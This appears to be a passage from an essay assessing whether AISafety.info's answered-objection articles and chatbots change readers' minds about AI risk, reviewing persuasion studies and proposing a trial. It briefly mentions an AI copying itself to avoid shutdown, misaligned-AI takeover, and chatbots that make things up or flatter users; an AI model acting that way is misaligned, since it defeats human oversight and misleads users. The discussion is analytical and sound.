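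The measure also counts movement in only one direction. Anyone who moved AI down the list went into the same category as people who didn't change its position. By that rule, 20% of participants in AI Impacts' main survey would count as converted, even though 15% moved the other way. Georgiadis also asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction, and the average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. This is a better measure, but the study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

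Asking people whether they have changed their minds isn't much better. In Noah Wilson's pilot study, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic AI risk after a three-minute explainer. *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people* presents a chatbot built to answer doubts about extinction risk. Its users rate how far it changed their minds. One commenter pointed out that a rating of ten out of ten doesn't prove anyone was persuaded. Mikhail Samin, who works on the chatbot, replied that he was optimistic because the top of the scale is labelled "completely changed my mind", and noted that some of the zeros came from people who already agreed.

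A much older experiment has the best design of any test of AI-risk essays described here. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, Scott Alexander reports assigning readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth dates. Four were about AI risk, including a draft of his own *Superintelligence FAQ*, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. Concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. The AI essays together raised concern more than the placebo did, but the differences among them weren't significant, so the question-and-answer format had no detectable advantage over an ordinary essay.

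His participants were fans of the blog, and 60% already knew the debate fairly well. About a third of them skipped the follow-up survey. But the result is probably a reasonable guess at what a good AISafety.info article might do for a willing reader.

### When sceptics and worried experts argue for weeks

Longer discussion might have more effect than a single article. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and went from a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 to 0.12%. The median worried participant went from 25% to 20%. Some of that shift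 did not come from the debate, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk. The team later published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the stalemate. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They were more willing to be persuaded by demonstrations, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down.

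Superforecasters who have thought about a question for 80 hours are harder to persuade than someone who has just started wondering whether an AI could be switched off. The study also measured overall probabilities, so a sceptic could have dropped one objection but kept the same estimate because of others. Still, the study suggests that AISafety.info would do better with these readers by adding documented cases to its articles than by refining its theoretical arguments.

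### Facts, fear and chatbots

Experiments with chatbots give more reason to think that evidence can change minds. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. When the AI was not told to persuade them and simply offered relevant facts and counterarguments, belief fell by 11.6 points, or a little over half a standard deviation. Telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and neither did halving the length of its replies. The effect was clearly smaller only when the AI was told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that such conversations also reduce belief when people think they are talking to a human.

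This is encouraging for AISafety.info, which has short articles and is open about its purpose. But a chatbot, unlike an article, can respond to the exact version of a belief that somebody holds. Conspiracy theories are also unusually easy to rebut with facts. Facts can refute some objections to AI risk, such as the claim that no AI has ever tried to avoid shutdown, but they can't settle whether society will have time to adapt.

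Persuasive answers can also be inaccurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human experts in written conversations, but a technique that works by supplying many facts could presumably work with false claims too. Even the brief version of the AI in *Just the Facts* made about 18 claims per conversation, far more than most people would check. Editors can verify an article once for all its readers, while a chatbot may make a new mistake in every conversation.

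Messages can also raise concern without answering objections. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's project at Oxford with 1,200 American participants, found that fear and the credibility of the message were key to making people see AI as risky. For winning support for regulation, showing that regulation could work seemed to matter even more. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. AISafety.info's articles on such harms mostly direct readers to the risk of extinction instead, which may reflect the right priorities but still be a poor way to get people to act.

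An experiment can sometimes answer an objection directly. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present problems and found that it does not (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). The editors could add this result to the articles about "the real concern".

### A trial the site could run

AISafety.info could test fairly cheaply whether its articles change readers' minds. It could pick one objection, such as the off switch, and recruit people who agree that "if an AI became dangerous, we could simply turn it off". Each person would be randomly assigned to read the site's article, a one-sided text of the same length that argues for AI risk without mentioning the off switch, or a text about something unrelated. Everyone would rate their agreement with the objection again and estimate the overall risk from AI,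 both immediately after reading and a month later.

The unrelated text would show how much people's answers change without reading about AI risk. The one-sided text would separate the effect of answering the objection from the effect of simply reading about AI risk. If readers of the article gave up the objection but kept their overall estimate, the answer worked, but their scepticism didn't rest on that objection. If the one-sided text did just as well on both questions, the editors could work on improving introductions instead of rebuttals.

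The trial should also include a true statement that both sceptics and worried researchers accept, to check whether the article makes readers doubt everything, as some of the climate pages may have done. It should count readers who move away from the site's view as carefully as those who move towards it.

The site would need about 600 people per group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over the one-sided text as small as the one O'Keefe found. If a third dropped out within the month, as in Alexander's experiment, it would have to start with about 2,700 people across the three groups. Recruiting them on the site would be slow. Only about 1.6% of the people who saw Skeptical Science's invitation answered its first question. At that rate, the 15,000 monthly visitors that AISafety.info reported in 2023 would yield about 240 people a month, many of whom wouldn't hold the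 objection. A paid survey panel could supply enough people in days, but the project struggles to pay its editors and may not have the money.

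## Whether the format helps readers inquire for themselves

A trial like that could show that an article changes readers' minds without showing that it helps them think. Readers may give up an objection because the answer is right, or because the editors left out the best reply to that answer. Readers who want to work out for themselves whether AI is dangerous need to tell these cases apart, and lists of questions and answers can make that hard.

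### Who gets the last word

AISafety.info's editors choose the questions, word them and answer them, so the sceptic never gets to respond. PauseAI's summary of sceptical arguments follows the same pattern even more plainly, with one bullet point giving the sceptics' claim and the next starting with "However". Real arguments continue past the first answer. For example, someone who reads that an AI could avoid shutdown by copying itself over the internet might ask where it would find enough computers to run on, and whether their owners would notice.

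AISafety.info does more than most reference works to let readers pursue a question beyond the answer given. Editors can add follow-up questions, and readers can comment on the document behind an answer. But visitors who read only the published answer won't see those comments.

The articles also link to their sources, so a reader can check a claim without trusting the editors, although the editors choose the links too. AISafety.info's list of other introductions has well over a hundred entries, most of which explain or argue for the risk. Some disagree with each other. For example, the list pairs "AGI Ruin", by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, with a reply by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on where he agrees and disagrees.

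For opposing arguments, the editors link to a separate document called "What are some arguments why AI safety might be less important?" How much it helps readers inquire for themselves depends on whether the editors leave those arguments unanswered or reply to each one, which isn't clear from the title.

AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing against existential risk from AI* (2022) is a clearer example of presenting sceptics' arguments without rebuttals. It is a bibliography that includes Maciej Cegłowski's talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". AISafety.info could link each objection article to a piece by someone who holds the objection, which would take very little work.

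Arguments that are left unanswered can still be weak. A commenter on AI Impacts' ten arguments called the counterarguments "consistently bad" and suspected that the team hadn't talked to good critics. As a stronger counterargument, the commenter suggested that language models learn a sophisticated understanding of human motives from human writing, which makes the old worry that an AI wouldn't understand what people want much less compelling.

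### A conclusion written in advance

Yudkowsky describes a more basic problem in *The Bottom Line* (2007). One of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and signs such as a blue stamp are evidence about which one. The owner of box B hires a "clever arguer", who writes at the bottom of a sheet that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B and leaves out the rest. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first, then writes that box B has an 85% chance of containing the diamond.

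The inquirer's number is evidence about the boxes because different signs would have led to a different number. The arguer would have written the same sentence whatever the signs were, so it is evidence only about which owner paid more.

An editor who starts an objection article usually knows roughly how it will end, but he may have spent years weighing the arguments beforehand. In that case, the article reports the result of an earlier inquiry, as do doctors' lists of questions and answers about vaccines. Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing people as clever arguers, because even the cleverest arguer may say something true, such as that the sun is shining.

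*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply on LessWrong, defends starting with a conclusion, arguing that an argument without a direction doesn't go anywhere. It suggests that bias does most of its harm later, when people check their arguments and stop too soon. Several commenters replied that a conclusion you are still willing to drop isn't a bottom line in Yudkowsky's sense. By that standard, it matters whether writing an article has ever led AISafety.info's editors to weaken or withdraw a claim. A public list of such changes would let readers check whether this has happened.

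Another commenter explained that readers can learn from someone who reports only favourable evidence by asking how much of it he would have found if he were wrong. Suppose boxes A and B are equally likely to be the right one, and each of ten independent signs has a 70% chance of pointing to the right box. The arguer mentions four signs that favour box B, which alone would make a reader about 97% sure of box B. But a reader who knows that the arguer examined all ten signs can infer that the other six pointed to box A, which lowers the chance of box B to 16%.

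AISafety.info's readers see the objections that the editors answered, but not how many the editors set aside because they had no good answer. Readers can partly make up for this by also reading the best advocates of the opposing view, as another participant in the same discussion advised.

### Missing objections and hidden doubts

A reader's own objection may not be on the list. In casual conversations with effective altruists, Trötzmüller found that some sceptics had well-reasoned arguments, while others hadn't come across convincing refutations that already existed. A searchable list of answers suits the second group. Someone in the first group may find only an answer to a cruder version of their argument and conclude that the site has nothing better.

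A long run of confident answers can also make experts seem more united than they are. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers found stronger opposition to such standard views than they had expected. They concluded that the field was more divided on many important questions than an outsider might think.

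Social pressure may hide some of this disagreement. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* mentions a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. When he told people this, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%. One commenter called his view a minority opinion but added that "we collectively don't know how hard alignment is." One anecdote and 17 interviews can't show how common such doubts are, but they are a reason not to write as though everyone in the field agreed.

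The best reply is that an expert can honestly give a settled answer without presenting a debate. Few people would want a page about vaccines to give half its space to opponents of vaccination. But in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), Scott Alexander complains that people treat all disagreements as if they were this lopsided.

Some claims about AI risk are settled, such as that developers train models rather than writing out their behaviour, and that AI agents exist. But even people who work on the problem disagree about how likely a misaligned AI is to kill everyone. The editors could state the settled claims confidently and be open about their uncertainty on the rest.

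### A chatbot that cites sources

AISafety.info's chatbot, Stampy, lets readers ask questions that aren't on the list. According to a March 2026 copy of AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot gives a human-written answer from the site if one exists. If not, it uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which it searches a curated collection of AI safety sources for relevant passages, has a language model summarise them, and shows the summary with links.

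*AI Safety Chatbot*, the team's announcement of a prototype in December 2023, describes the search in more detail. Software cuts collected articles into chunks of a fixed size and stores them in a database. The database can find the chunks closest in meaning to a question, even when the wording differs. Those chunks go into the language model's prompt, along with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite sources. Users could choose between three levels of difficulty, which changed the instructions but not the chunks.

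In the prototype, the language model always answered first and then recommended human-written answers to follow-up questions. The team has since put the human-written answers first. This probably improves accuracy, since the model, as the team admits, will sometimes make things up. But a reader whose objection matches an existing question now gets the same article they would have found by browsing.

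The prototype can write a new answer to an unusual objection, but the selection problem remains. The team described its collection of sources as "alignment literature", although users could suggest more. Someone who objects that AI will spread too slowly to be dangerous might get an accurate, well-cited summary of what alignment researchers think about that view, but no explanation of it from an economist who holds it. A fixed-size chunk of text may also include a claim but cut off the qualification in the next paragraph.

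### A chatbot that tries to convince

The chatbot that Mikhail Samin works on is meant to persuade people that AI is likely to kill everyone. Its developers wrote its instructions to explain why the problem is hard, and say they tried to make sure it uses only valid arguments. They estimate that about a third of its replies are "basically perfect". It asks visitors their age and profession, partly to tailor its explanations and partly to help the developers learn which framings work on which people. They see AISafety.info's chatbot as aiming to link to sources rather than to persuade.

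In the comments on the announcement, one visitor wrote that the website seemed intended to convince him, which put him on his guard. He suggested borrowing from motivational interviewing, a counselling method, by asking people what they already believe, listening, and questioning those beliefs only after establishing some common ground.

Someone from AISafety.info's chatbot project agreed that curiosity about people's beliefs would help, but said that it is hard to make language models curious. Pushing a model toward curiosity tends to make it flatter the user, and pushing it the other way may make it stick rigidly to whatever view its instructions contain. The team had improved its chatbot a lot but hadn't solved this problem.

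Samin's chatbot clung to its position with another commenter, who told it that humanity was probably playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded, rather than all six, and that humanity should stop either way. The chatbot kept trying to convince him that all six were loaded. Since he already agreed that humanity should stop, a curious partner might have asked how he thought humanity could survive if it didn't.

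Samin's team rejected the message "I care about your opinion, please share", partly because it would be misleading. That is fair, since pretending to be curious in order to persuade someone is worse than trying to persuade them openly. But AISafety.info's editors have a real reason to be curious, because they need to know which objections people hold. One commenter proposed that the chatbot survey users by collecting and sorting their objections. Samin's team replied that it was slightly more interested in what convinces people. Such a survey would still suit AISafety.info well.

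### Methods that favour the truth

In his essay, Alexander divides methods of winning an argument into symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon works equally well for any side. A health agency can make a moving documentary about a smoker who died of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. People who use only symmetric weapons win about as often when they are wrong as when they are right. Careful debate is an asymmetric weapon, because under good conditions the side that is right can find better evidence.

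A list of answered objections can defend a false position almost as well as a true one. In 1960 a tobacco company could have published one about smoking, with a confident reply to every worry and links to accurate research on other causes of cancer. Citations help readers reach the truth only if readers follow them and can also find the evidence the writers left out.

The same issue came up in the discussion of Samin's chatbot. When someone asked the developers to publish their instructions, they refused because others could use them for "low-integrity stuff". Another commenter pointed out that a chatbot might use only honest arguments even if somebody could easily adapt its code for dishonest purposes. A third wondered whether language models would be even better at convincing people that AI is not a big risk.

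To investigate that last question, researchers could give the same model equally careful instructions for arguing each side, require it to use only true claims, and measure which version changes more minds. If both did equally well, a reader could learn very little about AI from being persuaded by either one.

Alexander admits that debate is slow, doesn't scale, and works only on people willing to take part in good faith. AISafety.info can reach thousands of people who would never sit through an eight-week debate. Alexander also thinks it is fine to use symmetric weapons as long as nobody mistakes them for a long-term solution, because the other side will use them.

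The distinction matters more because the team has admitted that the views it spreads might be wrong. In the same 2023 funding application, the team said it planned to let other websites embed AISafety.info's search function and expected campaign groups to use its articles on social media. A mistaken answer could therefore spread well beyond the site's readers.

The team's other fear is that readers might come to believe in AI's power but not in the difficulty of alignment. This could happen even if every article were correct. A visitor might read an answer about how capable AI could become, leave before reaching the one about alignment, and decide to invest in an AI company.

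### Design choices that would serve inquiry, and their costs

Putting a date on each answer would be the easiest improvement. AISafety.info already warns that some of the introductions it recommends are over five years old and say little about modern AI, and its own articles need the same warning. Readers would also see how rarely a small team can revise 300 articles, and some would dismiss old answers that are still correct.

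The editors could also say how confident they are. If they gave a single percentage, readers would ask whose it was, and those who distrust such estimates, including some who raise the Pascal's mugging objection, would distrust this one too. Giving the range of views among named researchers would be more informative, but someone would have to collect those views and keep them current.

Each article could name a finding that would change the writers' minds. The article on AI as a tool might say that the editors would worry less if independent auditors gave agents wide freedom for several years and rarely caught one evading a restriction. Sceptics would then know what evidence to look for. But volunteers who agree on an answer may disagree about what would refute it, and critics would hold them to whatever they wrote.

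Inviting sceptics to review the wording would take more work. The team said in 2023 that it wanted more contact with experts, which could include experts who think the site is mistaken. Alexander suggests going further, with articles that two opponents write together and that include only what both approve. His example is a joint study by researchers who disagreed about whether correcting people's false beliefs backfires. They found that it generally doesn't. A joint article about AI risk would be slow to write and might end up bland, and the best-known sceptics may not want to spend weeks improving a site they disagree with.

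The hardest change would be to mark strong objections as unanswered. Grace does this in her list of gaps in the case for AI risk, where she writes that she may think a gap can probably be filled, but "I just don't know what goes in it." AISafety.info's editors could say the same about an objection without abandoning their overall view. But unanswered objections seem to make a message less persuasive. Some readers would leave less worried, and donors who fund the site to raise concern about AI might not like that.
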